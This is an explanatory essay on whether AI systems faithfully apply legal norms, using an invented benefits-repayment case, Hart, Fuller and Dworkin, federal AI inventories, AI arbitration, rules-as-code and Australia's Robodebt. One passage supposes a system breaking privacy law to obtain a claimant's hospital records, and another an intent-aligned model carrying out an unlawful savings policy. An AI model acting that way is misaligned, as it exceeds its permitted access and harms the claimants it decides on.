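# Faithful implementation of legal norms by AI systems

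## Who applies legal rules, and what changes when an AI does

A legal norm is a rule or standard, made by a recognised authority such as a legislature or an agency, that sets out what people must, may or must not do. Norms take effect through the people who apply them, such as caseworkers, tax inspectors, police officers and judges. These people interpret the norms, and sometimes hesitate or refuse to apply them. Courts, agencies and companies have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems, which raises the question of whether such a system applies the law or changes it. Faithful application means deciding each case within what the law permits, without being influenced by factors the law excludes. A distortion is a departure from faithful application, either in a single decision or in the pattern across many.

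The subject draws on legal theory, where scholars have long disagreed about what determines a norm's meaning, and on AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as some specified people, rules or values require. A system can do exactly what an agency wants and still violate the law, because what the agency wants may be unlawful.

### From a suspected breach to an appeal

Enforcement covers detecting a possible breach, finding facts, interpreting the norm, imposing a sanction and hearing an appeal. An invented norm from a benefits office shows how much human work these steps involve: *a claimant who, without good cause, fails to report higher income within ten days must repay the excess benefit.* The monthly benefit falls by fifty cents for every extra dollar of monthly pay. One claimant's pay rises by $200 a month on 1 March. She spends 3 to 9 March in hospital and reports the rise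 on 20 April, forty days after the deadline. By then the office has paid her March and April benefits at the old rate.

Before a legal norm can be applied, someone has to notice that it may apply. A clerk who sees a late report may open a file, or may decide that the sum is too small to pursue and move on to the next letter. The norm does not give the clerk the power to ignore the report, but an office with more letters than its staff can handle will do so anyway. Because no file exists, nobody reviews that choice.

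If the clerk does open a file, an official has to establish what happened. The payslip may be dated March for work done in February. The claimant may insist that she telephoned on 10 March and that nobody logged the call, and the official must then decide whether to believe her.

The next step is to interpret the text. The ten days could run from the pay rise or from the payslip, and Sundays may or may not count. "Excess benefit" also has two readings. The office overpaid $100 in March and $100 in April, but suppose the March payment went out on the first of the month, before any report could have reached the office. The excess is $200 if it means everything above the correct rate, and $100 if it means only what the late report caused. The week in hospital is a good explanation for missing the 11 March deadline, but a poor one for not reporting until 20 April.

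The word "must" requires the official to demand the money but usually leaves the timetable to the official, so a lenient one can spread $200 over a year. A reviewer can reopen every one of these steps, but only if the claimant appeals.

### The rule, the standard and the discretion

A rule, such as "within ten days", fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "good cause", leaves judgement to whoever applies it. Discretion is the freedom that the law leaves, openly or in practice, to the person applying it. The official who weighs the hospital stay has open discretion, but the clerk who lets a small case go has it only in practice.

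The rule also needs interpretation, since someone must decide whether Sundays count. But once an authority has decided, the answer applies to every later claimant, whereas "good cause" requires a new judgement each time.

In real law, too, a rule and a standard can govern the same question. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a car-accident dispute that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann devised for an experiment on judges. The injured passenger's non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the passenger can recover $500,000 more under Nebraska law. A Wyoming court chooses between the two states' laws by a rule, applying the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"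 to the case.

Klerman and Spamann designed the case so that the correct answer under the standard was the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who chose the other state may have been using the discretion the standard allows, and so may not have departed from the law. Anyone who scores a machine against the law will face the same difficulty. Departures from a rule are fairly easy to count, but under a standard it can be hard to tell a departure from a disagreement that the law allows.

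### Code, scores and language models

The oldest way to have a machine apply a norm is to write the norm as a program. For the benefit norm, the core of the program is short. If the report arrived more than ten days after the rise, the program adds up the benefit paid in each month, subtracts the benefit due, and demands the difference. A computer will do this arithmetic without error for a million claimants. However, the programmer has to decide how to treat Sundays and the March payment before the first case arrives, and no formula exists for "good cause". Programmers usually replace that standard with a list (a hospital stay of more than five days, a death in the family), send such cases to a person, or leave the exception out. A program like this has no aims, so alignment means only that its instructions match the norm. Coded systems have their own history of failures, and the first thing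 to check is whether the instructions matched the norm.

To build a statistical score, developers fit a model to old files and their outcomes. The model turns the features of a new file, such as the type of job or the number of earlier late reports, into a number, such as a 0.8 probability that the claimant has unreported income. The office picks a threshold and investigates everyone above it. The score measures how closely a claimant resembles people the office caught in the past, rather than applying the norm to her. The people caught are not quite the same as the people who broke the rule. If clerks in one district opened twice as many files as clerks elsewhere, claimants in that district may score higher for the same conduct. Alignment therefore depends on what the developers chose to predict and on what the office does with the score. A high score may be a good reason to look at a file,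 but it is not evidence that the claimant failed to report a particular pay rise.

Language models are the newest of the three. Developers train a model to predict text in a very large body of writing, then train it further by rewarding some answers over others until it behaves roughly as they want. An office can give it the norm, the claimant's file and the hospital letter, and ask for a decision with reasons. Unlike the other two, a language model can apply the words "good cause" as they stand and weigh a week in hospital against forty days of delay. But nobody wrote down how it should weigh them, so the result depends on its training, most of which had nothing to do with this office or this statute.

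Alignment, in its fuller sense, is distinct from competence. A model that miscounts the ten days has made a mistake, whereas one that counts correctly but favours claimants who write movingly, because its training rewarded sympathy, has a disposition with no basis in the law. Alignment also raises the question of whose wishes the model serves. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, and for a model in a benefits office, the agency, the company that built the model and the legislature all have some claim to be the principal. An intent-aligned AI reliably does what its principal intends, lawful or not. If the head of the agency wants to save money by finding no cause good enough, an intent-aligned model will do so, which is one reason some researchers propose law-following AI, designed to refuse illegal orders.

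An office can combine all three, using a score to select the files, a language model to read the excuses, and ordinary code to calculate the sum. An error in the score then changes whose excuses the model reads.

### How much of this work AI does now

The broadest count comes from the United States government. An executive order, a statute and a White House memorandum require most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, according to the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists into this inventory. The 2025 edition, released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 entries a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

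That figure needs qualification before it can support conclusions about law. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the uses, about half. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a growth rate of nearly 70% instead of a doubling, which implies a larger base for 2024. It attributes part of the rise to a change in reporting, since NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects. The inventory also undercounts AI use because it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common off-the-shelf products together instead of listing each use, so a caseworker's question to an office chatbot about "good cause"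 may not appear as a separate entry.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact". *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says the label covers any use that can influence an agency's decision on something of legal or material weight to a member of the public. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these uses, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. Even the high-impact count is only a rough measure of how many uses apply legal norms. The Veterans Affairs entries that Government Executive cites include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres, and neither obviously applies a norm to anybody. FedScoop describes a clearer case at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, where two tools do the first reading at the detection stage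 of enforcement. They pick out job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

Many federal judges have used AI in their work, but fewer use it regularly. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) wrote to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in judicial work, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The margin does not account for the chance that judges interested in AI were more likely to reply. Only 22.4% used a tool weekly or daily.

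The purposes matter more here than the total. Thirty per cent of the judges used AI for legal research and 15.5% used it to review documents. Of the 110 judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' question, five (4.5%) ticked "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) ticked "make decisions". But a research tool that selects the precedents a judge sees also influences interpretation, even if the judge makes every decision. One judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI write a memo on a question she had already researched; ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist.

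State courts look similar. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 judges and court staff. A large majority used AI in some way, mostly through public chatbots, but only slightly more than 10% worked in a court that had built AI into its operations.

Private arbitration, in which parties agree to take a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, has gone furthest towards having a machine decide disputes. The American Arbitration Association, which received 580,000 cases in 2025, opened its "AI Arbitrator" that November to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. It had trained the system on its past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It has since added commercial cases.

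The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a procedure that both parties must opt into. The parties submit their claims and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any necessary changes and issues the award. The parties see neither the AI's analysis nor its draft.

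Demand has been slow. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It gave the same figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed them to early testing, so they are better read as a forecast than as a record of finished disputes.

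### Advising and deciding

An AI system can advise a person who has the authority to decide, or it can make decisions that take effect unless somebody steps in. In the benefits office, an advising system would write the caseworker a note that the hospital stay looks like a weak excuse, while a deciding system would send out the demand for $200 itself.

In practice, whether an AI system advises or decides depends on what the person does with its output, even though the formal distinction is clear and every official description of the AI Arbitrator classes it as advisory. A caseworker who signs eighty such notes a day without opening the files has the authority to decide but does not use it.

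American agencies classify their AI systems by whether the output is the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who studied the inventory, said that many agencies had relied on this test, and called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thinks the test is hard to apply because most such systems inform a human. Friedler would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is much easier to answer, but the answer would be yes for a great many tools, including the judges' research software, and an agency that must supervise everything closely will probably supervise little of it well. Still, the narrow test has the worse flaw, because it exempts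 AI that drafts decisions for a tired official to sign.

Courts have begun to face this problem in arbitration. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first case in which a party asked a court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role. A Canadian court has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance when the award contains no invented citations. One way would be to compare the AI's draft with the final award, but the parties to an AI Arbitrator case never see the draft. An institution that kept both could at least count how often its arbitrators change the result and check whether they do so when the draft was wrong.

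Some governments allow automated decisions but attach duties to them. A Canadian federal directive requires a risk score and an impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires the state to tell people when an algorithm has decided their case, open the algorithm to public records requests and allow an appeal to a human reviewer. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) calls the act arguably the international gold standard. The act guarantees human review only on appeal. Under such a law, a claimant who receives an automated demand for $200 would have to appeal before a person considered her week in hospital.

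## What it means to apply a rule faithfully

The usual standards for reviewing the $200 demand are the text of the norm, the intention of the people who enacted it, the purpose it serves, and the settled practice of the officials who apply it. In most cases these lead to the same decision, and nobody needs to choose between them. When they lead to different decisions, saying that an official or a machine applied the norm "faithfully" means little without specifying which standard was followed. The best-known argument over that choice dates from 1958 and concerns a public park.

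### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate rules to one another. These instances form a "core of settled meaning", surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Logic alone cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because somebody must first decide whether, for example, a toy car is a vehicle. Hart thought a sensible judge would decide this in the light of social aims.

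This gave Hart an unusual view of formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or the merits of the outcome. He thought the real fault of judges accused of formalism was that they failed to notice, or pretended not to notice, that a case lay in the penumbra. Their critics tend to accuse them of using too much logic. Such a judge might think of an ordinary car, which runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power, and treat those features as the test of a vehicle in every context. That test would count an electric toy car as a vehicle but exclude a bicycle. A programmer who replaces "good cause" with "a hospital stay of more than five days" does much the same thing.

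Hart still refused to count the social aims as part of the law. He argued that doing so makes every legal question seem penumbral, open to reconsideration in light of policy. He insisted that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines".

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that words alone could draw those lines. Suppose some residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller probably had little objection to Hart's penumbra, and used the truck to challenge the idea that language fixes the core. On Fuller's account, a noisy car is an easy case because the rule would exclude it whether its purpose was to keep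 the park quiet or to protect pedestrians, and readers consider that purpose so quickly that they do not notice doing it.

Fuller's other example, which is harder to dismiss, is a statute that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Under the statute's wording, only the passenger is guilty. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would have violated a duty of fidelity to law, and evidently thought not.

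His view of the passenger is easier to accept than his view of the man with the blanket. Sparing someone whom the words cover does not harm that person, but the man with the blanket could have read the statute carefully and concluded that he was safe as long as he stayed awake. Hart mentions, without endorsing it, the view that a court should read a criminal statute as an ordinary person would understand it, even if this sacrifices other values to some extent. That view is more persuasive when a different reading would enlarge the offence.

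Fuller recognized that a judge who interprets a law by its purpose can go too far. He imagined one who reasons that a ban on selling absinthe exists to promote health, that absinthe is a wholesome drink, and that the statute therefore requires its general sale. He thought the "structure" of a law prevents this, meaning the way its parts fit together and fit with other rules. A judge may be creative within that structure but must not go beyond it. Fuller conceded that this answer was less clear than Hart's standards demanded and that structure has a penumbra of its own. An office that instructs a language model to follow the purpose of a norm would run the same risk, and telling the model to respect the norm's structure would give it little guidance.

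Fuller's method also conflates intention with purpose. He wrote that to interpret a rule, people must put themselves in the position of its drafters and work out what the drafters thought "ought to be". But the drafters' intention can differ from the rule's purpose, especially in cases they never imagined.

In *The Model of Rules*, Ronald Dworkin (1967) criticized Hart on different grounds, arguing that the law contains principles as well as rules. In his account, a rule either applies to a case or does not, while a principle has a weight and can be outweighed by another in one case without ceasing to be law. One principle is that nobody should profit from their own wrong. A New York court relied on it in 1889 to stop a murderer from inheriting under his victim's will, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Dworkin concluded that judges are never free to choose as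 they please, because they must weigh principles whenever the rules don't settle a case. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both this conclusion and the division between rules and principles on which it rests.

On Hart's view, two officials can decide the same hard case differently without either departing from the law, whereas on Dworkin's, at least one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can prove which.

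### The late report under each view

The claimant's pay rose on 1 March. She spent a week in hospital early that month and reported the rise on 20 April, by which time she had received $200 too much.

An official who looks only at the text will find her report late, since fifty days is more than ten however they are counted. Whether she had good cause is harder to decide, because the text supports either extreme and gives little help in choosing. Under the norm, good cause must relate to the failure to report *within ten days*, and she spent seven of those ten days in hospital. If that is good cause for missing the deadline of 11 March, she owes nothing, because the text sets no second deadline for people who have recovered. If it is not, perhaps because she was at home for the other three days, she owes $200, because "excess benefit" in its ordinary sense means everything above the correct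 rate.

Intention might help. Suppose the minister who introduced the norm told the legislature that claimants should return every dollar paid in error, and that illness should excuse them only while it lasts. That points to $200. But the legislators voted on the norm's wording, and most of them may never have heard the speech.

Applying the norm according to its purpose gives a different figure, which depends on what that purpose is. If the norm exists to get information to the office in time to correct the next payment, the claimant owes only the $100 overpaid in April, which a prompt report would have prevented. If it exists to protect the budget, she owes $200. In the park example, it made no difference whether the rule was meant to protect quiet or safety, because a car threatens both.

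Settled practice may produce yet another result. Suppose caseworkers have for years accepted any hospital letter that overlaps the ten days, without asking what the claimant did afterwards. Under that practice she owes nothing, and if the office pursued her she could fairly complain that last year's claimants with similar letters paid nothing. But practice can preserve a mistake for decades, and a model trained on old files will reproduce the practice whether or not it was lawful.

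An official who followed Dworkin would look for the principles behind all this. The principle that people should not gain by keeping quiet counts against her, but the principle that they may spend in good faith what the state pays them counts in her favour. Another official could weigh the two principles differently, and Dworkin's theory implies that one of the officials would be wrong.

### Official action and the declared rule

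Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) sets out eight requirements for governing people through enacted rules. The last is congruence between official action and declared rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) summarizes the other seven as requiring that rules be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable. These would be worth little without congruence, because a clear and public rule can't guide anyone if officials apply a different one.

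The encyclopedia also points out that laws both impose requirements on citizens and tell officials what to do when citizens fail to comply. The invented practice on hospital letters works well enough as an instruction to officials. But a claimant who has never heard of it may pay the $200 without sending in her letter, so only people who happen to know about the practice will benefit.

Congruence does not settle the choice between text and purpose. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) at one point describes the requirement as administering rules consistently with their purpose, but elsewhere adopts the legal philosopher David Luban's summary that officials must see that the law is "administered and enforced as it is written". The man with the blanket goes free under Luban's wording but may well pay five dollars under the purpose-based one. Congruence does count against any reading that the public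 could not have discovered, such as one based on an intention recorded only in the drafters' private papers.

Harmon also recounts Hart's objection that the eight requirements are rules of efficiency with no moral content, and that a poisoner could follow similar principles. Even if Hart is right, congruence can still be a test of fidelity. An official who applies a cruel law exactly as the legislature published it is faithful to that law, whether or not anyone should apply it.

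### A working definition

The following working definition, which none of these philosophers proposed, is meant to avoid choosing one of these targets as correct, because a definition that did so would be useless to anyone who preferred another.

For each case, the facts on which an official may lawfully rely determine which decisions the law permits. A distorted outcome is a decision the law does not permit. A distorted pattern is one in which the official's choices among permitted decisions vary with a factor the law excludes.

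One way to define P(x) is to include every decision that a competent court in that legal system would allow to stand. For the claimant, it probably contains $0, $100 and $200, since a respectable argument supports each. A demand for $300 falls outside it. If an appeal court then rules that "excess benefit" covers only what the late report caused, $200 drops out of the set, both for her and for later claimants in her position. P(x) is therefore large where the law is unsettled and shrinks as authorities settle it.

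Dworkin would object that even a hard case has only one permitted decision. Someone who agrees can still use the definition, but P(x) then contains the decisions that a reviewer cannot show to be wrong, so some mistakes will go undetected.

Distorted patterns need a comparison across cases. Write r for everything about a case that the law counts as relevant, z for a factor that it excludes, and d for a permitted decision. An undistorted pattern satisfies

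Pr(d | r, z) = Pr(d | r)

for every d and z. In words, once the relevant facts are fixed, knowing the excluded factor should not help anyone predict the decision.

Suppose 1,000 claimants have files that match hers in every relevant respect. Half of them write fluent letters and half write halting ones. The office excuses 350 of the fluent writers (70%) and 200 of the halting writers (40%). Each decision lies inside P(x), so no claimant could win an appeal by pointing to her own file alone. Yet the rates differ by fluency, which has no bearing on good cause. At the fluent writers' rate, the office would have excused 150 more halting writers. The definition does not determine which rate is better.

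The test is harder to apply than the arithmetic suggests. Fluent writers may include more detail about their illness, in which case their files do not match the others and part of the gap is legitimate. An office that stopped excusing anyone would also pass, unless it made the change for an excluded reason, such as a savings target. Whether customary leniency is part of the law is a separate problem.

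A lottery would also meet the definition, since a coin toss does not respond to fluency or anything else. Hart remarked that a court that decides as blindly as the caricature of a formalist judge might as well toss a penny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the procedural demands of the rule of law include a right to hear reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments. Where the law grants that right, the definition should count the reasons as part of the decision. P(x) then includes a demand for $100 with a proper reason, but not the same demand based on a coin toss.

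### Accuracy, consistency, fairness and obedience

People who evaluate AI systems often measure accuracy, which is close to fidelity but can differ from it. Accuracy usually means agreement with a reference answer. If the reference answers come from the past decisions of an office that favoured fluent writers, a model can score 95% and reproduce the favouritism almost perfectly. If the reference answer for the claimant is $100, the scorer will mark $0 and $200 as errors although the law permits both. Factual accuracy also differs from fidelity. An official who relies on a payslip with a wrong date that nobody could have spotted may apply the norm faithfully and still arrive at the wrong sum.

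Consistency is easier to separate from faithfulness. A program that demands $300 from everyone in the claimant's position is consistent but always wrong. Two caseworkers who demand $0 and $100 on identical files are inconsistent, even though both amounts are within P(x).

Fairness concerns the law's content as well as its application. Hart gives the example of courts under the Nazi regime that sentenced people for criticising it. A judge could have chosen those sentences intelligently, in light of the aim of terrorising the public, and such decisions would have served the law's purpose. Conversely, an official who waives the $200 for a struggling parent who has no excuse may be acting fairly but outside the law.

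Obeying the law while doing the job is different from applying a rule faithfully. A system might break privacy law to obtain the claimant's hospital records and still reach a decision within P(x). It might also obey every law that binds it and misread "good cause", because willingness to obey the law does not make a system good at reading benefit rules. The two overlap when a system knowingly issues an unlawful demand, which a law-following AI should refuse to do.

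### Whether AI removes judgement or moves it

When P(x) has several members, somebody has to choose among them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, the American law professors Coan and Surden argue that a machine cannot make that choice neutrally when interpreting the United States Constitution, though lawyers have long hoped one might. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which people can move, spread out or concentrate moral and political judgement but cannot get rid of it. Their argument runs roughly as follows, premise by premise.

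- P1: A disputed constitutional text allows more than one reading, and choosing between the readings takes moral or political judgement.
- P2: A language model that answers the question adopts one of the readings, often without the user seeing that there was a choice.
- P3: Which reading it adopts depends on things that people select, such as the model, the wording of the question and any instructions about method.
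- P4: Selecting those things well requires the same kind of moral and political judgement as choosing the reading directly.
- Conclusion: Handing the question to a model moves the judgement elsewhere and does not remove it.

For P2, Coan and Surden rely on a small example from 2024. The Third Amendment forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked two models whether it would stop the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's house. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude 3 Opus answered that it would, because the amendment protects homes against government intrusion. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, Coan and Surden conclude that neither answer was wrong in any straightforward sense. That conclusion is a little generous, because Claude also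 stated that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government". Anyone can check this claim against the case law, and if it is false, part of the disagreement was a plain error.

One paper bases its argument on a simulation that put questions about abortion and affirmative action to two models. When the prompt specified no method, both models followed existing Supreme Court precedent. When told to use originalism, which reads the Constitution by its meaning at the time of adoption, both overruled that precedent. They then reversed themselves every time they were given standard counterarguments. Models have changed a great deal since then, and newer ones might change their answers less readily. The paper's argument would still hold, because someone would have to decide whether to ask for originalism.

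P4 is the weakest step. An agency can pick the cheapest model, keep the supplier's default instructions and never think about interpretation. Coan and Surden would presumably reply that this too is a choice that needs justification. They would be right, but a choice can need justification without anyone having thought about it. The argument establishes that people remain responsible for the reading, but not that any of them will exercise judgement, and in a careless agency nobody may. Nor does it show that the amount of judgement stays constant, as the word "conservation" might suggest. Coan and Surden describe the analogy with physics as rough and accept that no one can readily quantify judgement.

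No reading of the benefit norm's ten-day rule puts a report on day fifty inside the ten days, so P1 is false and the argument does not apply. The legislature exercised judgement when it chose ten days over fourteen, and a programmer did so when deciding whether Sundays count, but somebody would have had to make those choices even without AI. Coan and Surden allow for such cases, accepting that AI might eventually help courts with routine questions that have fairly clear answers, as long as there is a sound way of deciding which questions are routine.

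Applying that proviso takes some judgement. Fuller's dozing passenger looks routine to anyone who reads only the words of the rule, and so does a claimant who handed her report to the wrong office on day nine. But one decision about how to sort cases can cover many thousands of files, so each file needs much less judgement.

All the premises apply to some extent to "good cause". A manager can decide the claimant's case without seeing her file. She loses if the manager instructs the model to accept an excuse only if it covers the whole delay, and she wins if the manager instructs it to accept any serious illness during the ten days. If no one writes such an instruction, the answer depends on how the developer trained the model, and the developer may never have considered benefit claims.

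When a caseworker weighs a claimant's hospital stay against a delay, a reviewer can ask why the caseworker decided as they did. The manager's instruction applies to every claimant in advance, so in effect it turns a standard into a rule that no legislature enacted. If the office doesn't publish the instruction, claimants face a norm they cannot read, which is the gap between official action and declared rule that Fuller warned about. Publishing it would close part of that gap and give claimants something definite to challenge on appeal.

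## Rules translated into program code

Turning a whole legal norm into software is often called rules as code. The programmer has to settle every open point in the norm, because a computer cannot run a vague instruction, whereas a manager who tells a model how to read "good cause" settles only one point for every claimant. The practice is much older than language models. Researchers had written the British Nationality Act as a logic program by 1986.

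### What happens to a statute on the way

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers the profit from selling a home, shows how much a programmer has to reconstruct. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) use it as their main example in *Catala*, and a lawyer who worked with them considered it one of the hardest sections of the tax code. The general rule exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale. The next paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000. Later paragraphs double the cap for many married couples and deny the exemption to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. They also give the $500,000 cap to a widow or widower who sells within two years of the spouse's death, if the couple qualified for it just before the death.

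Suppose a widow makes a profit of $450,000 selling her house eighteen months after her husband died. A program that applied only the first cap would tax $200,000 of it, while one that included the paragraph on surviving spouses would tax nothing. If she had used the exemption on another house a year earlier, the whole $450,000 would be taxable. Statutes tend to state the general case first and amend it later, sometimes several pages on, whereas programmers usually test for special cases first. Programmers therefore have to reorder the rules themselves, and can get the wrong result if they overlook a paragraph.

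The 2021 version of Merigoux and colleagues' software stored every duration as a number of days, so the programmer had to decide even how many days make "two years". If the husband died on 1 March 2023 and the widow sells on 1 March 2025, 731 days have passed, because 2024 was a leap year. A program that counts two years as 730 days would treat her sale as a day late and tax $200,000 of her profit.

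Even designers who read a norm carefully can lose part of it when they turn it into code. A program records each case in a fixed set of fields. A program for the benefit norm has no field for the clerk's habit of letting small cases go, and it has one for the official's freedom to spread out a repayment only if somebody thought to add it. A program may also lack a fact the norm depends on, and its designers may then substitute a fact they do have.

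The way agencies organise the work adds to the problem. Merigoux and colleagues found that lawyers in French agencies read the statute and write a specification in ordinary language. Programmers then write the code from that specification, often without looking at the statute. In one agency, programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the specification meant. The lawyers also wrote the test cases for the finished program, but budget limits meant there were few of them and their quality varied.

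### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like the easiest law to code, since it is a number and speeding is usually an offence whatever the driver's reasons. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*. Two of them presented the paper at a Stanford conference, which Robohub covered in *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each wrote a program to issue tickets for the drive. One group was told to enforce the letter of the law, another was told to enforce its intent, and a third worked from a specification that had gone through legal review.

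*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes programs that, for the same drive, issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. It reports that the programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than police officers would. A reviewed specification reduced the differences between programs but did not remove them.

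Much of the spread arose because the programmers had to decide whether each sensor reading above the limit was a separate offence. Traffic law had rarely needed to answer this question, because an officer with a speed gun measures a car once, while a sensor measures it continuously. The programs could therefore disagree without any arithmetical mistake. When a sensor takes one reading a second and a car spends six minutes above the limit, the driver gets 360 tickets if each reading is a separate offence and one ticket if the whole period is a single offence.

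These programmers had no legal training, so lawyers might have done better, but some evidence suggests that legal training alone would not be enough. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act, and their versions differed unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

### Catala

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, to keep the code close to the law. The programmer copies a paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the matching code beneath it. The code can state a general rule and add exceptions later, following the statute's order. In the widow's case, the $250,000 cap is the default, and the paragraph on surviving spouses becomes an exception that replaces the figure when its conditions hold. If two conflicting definitions apply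 and neither has priority, the program stops and shows where both are, whereas an ordinary program would typically use whichever came first.

Merigoux and colleagues also proved mathematically that the core steps of translating Catala into a more conventional form preserve its meaning. The proof rules out errors in those steps, but it cannot show that the Catala code matches the statute. For that, they rely on a lawyer and a programmer working through the text together.

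Merigoux and colleagues' largest test was the French family benefit, which depends on the number of children, household income, custody arrangements and place of residence. The rules fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code, plus various executive orders. The Catala version came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and its results matched those of the official online simulator in every case they compared. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read the source code behind it, part of a public project called OpenFisca. By checking that code against the article of law, they found an error that comparing outputs had missed. In the overseas territories, the income cap on the benefit does not apply to families with one child, but OpenFisca applied it. Its maintainers fixed the code after the team reported the problem.

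It is less certain whether lawyers can do such checking. Merigoux and colleagues showed Catala code for section 121 to 18 French law students with no programming experience, after deliberately reversing one comparison sign in it. After a question session, seven students were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the reversed sign, so the other five approved code with an error they had missed. Merigoux and colleagues called this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students were also reading foreign tax law.

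### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong for a different reason. The program carried out its instructions, but the instructions did not match the law. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group that reproduces part of the Royal Commission's report, puts the initial scale at 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had yearly figures, so the scheme divided each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights.

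A person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half. Their tax record shows $26,000, which the program treats as $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. The person claims it only in the 13 fortnights without work, truthfully declares no income, and receives $6,500. If they had earned $1,000 in each of those fortnights, as the program assumes, they would have been entitled to $100 a fortnight, or $1,300 in total. The program therefore calculates a debt of $5,200, although the person owes nothing.

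Suppose a second person earns a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year, claims the benefit for the same 13 fortnights and falsely declares no income. This person does owe $5,200. The two people have identical tax totals and declarations, so no program using only those records could tell them apart. The department needed payslips or bank records, or else had to leave the case alone.

Deanna Amato, whose case was close to the first example, worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit only in the second half of the year. The scheme averaged her wages over the whole year. Her court challenge in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford had criticised the averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income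 averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

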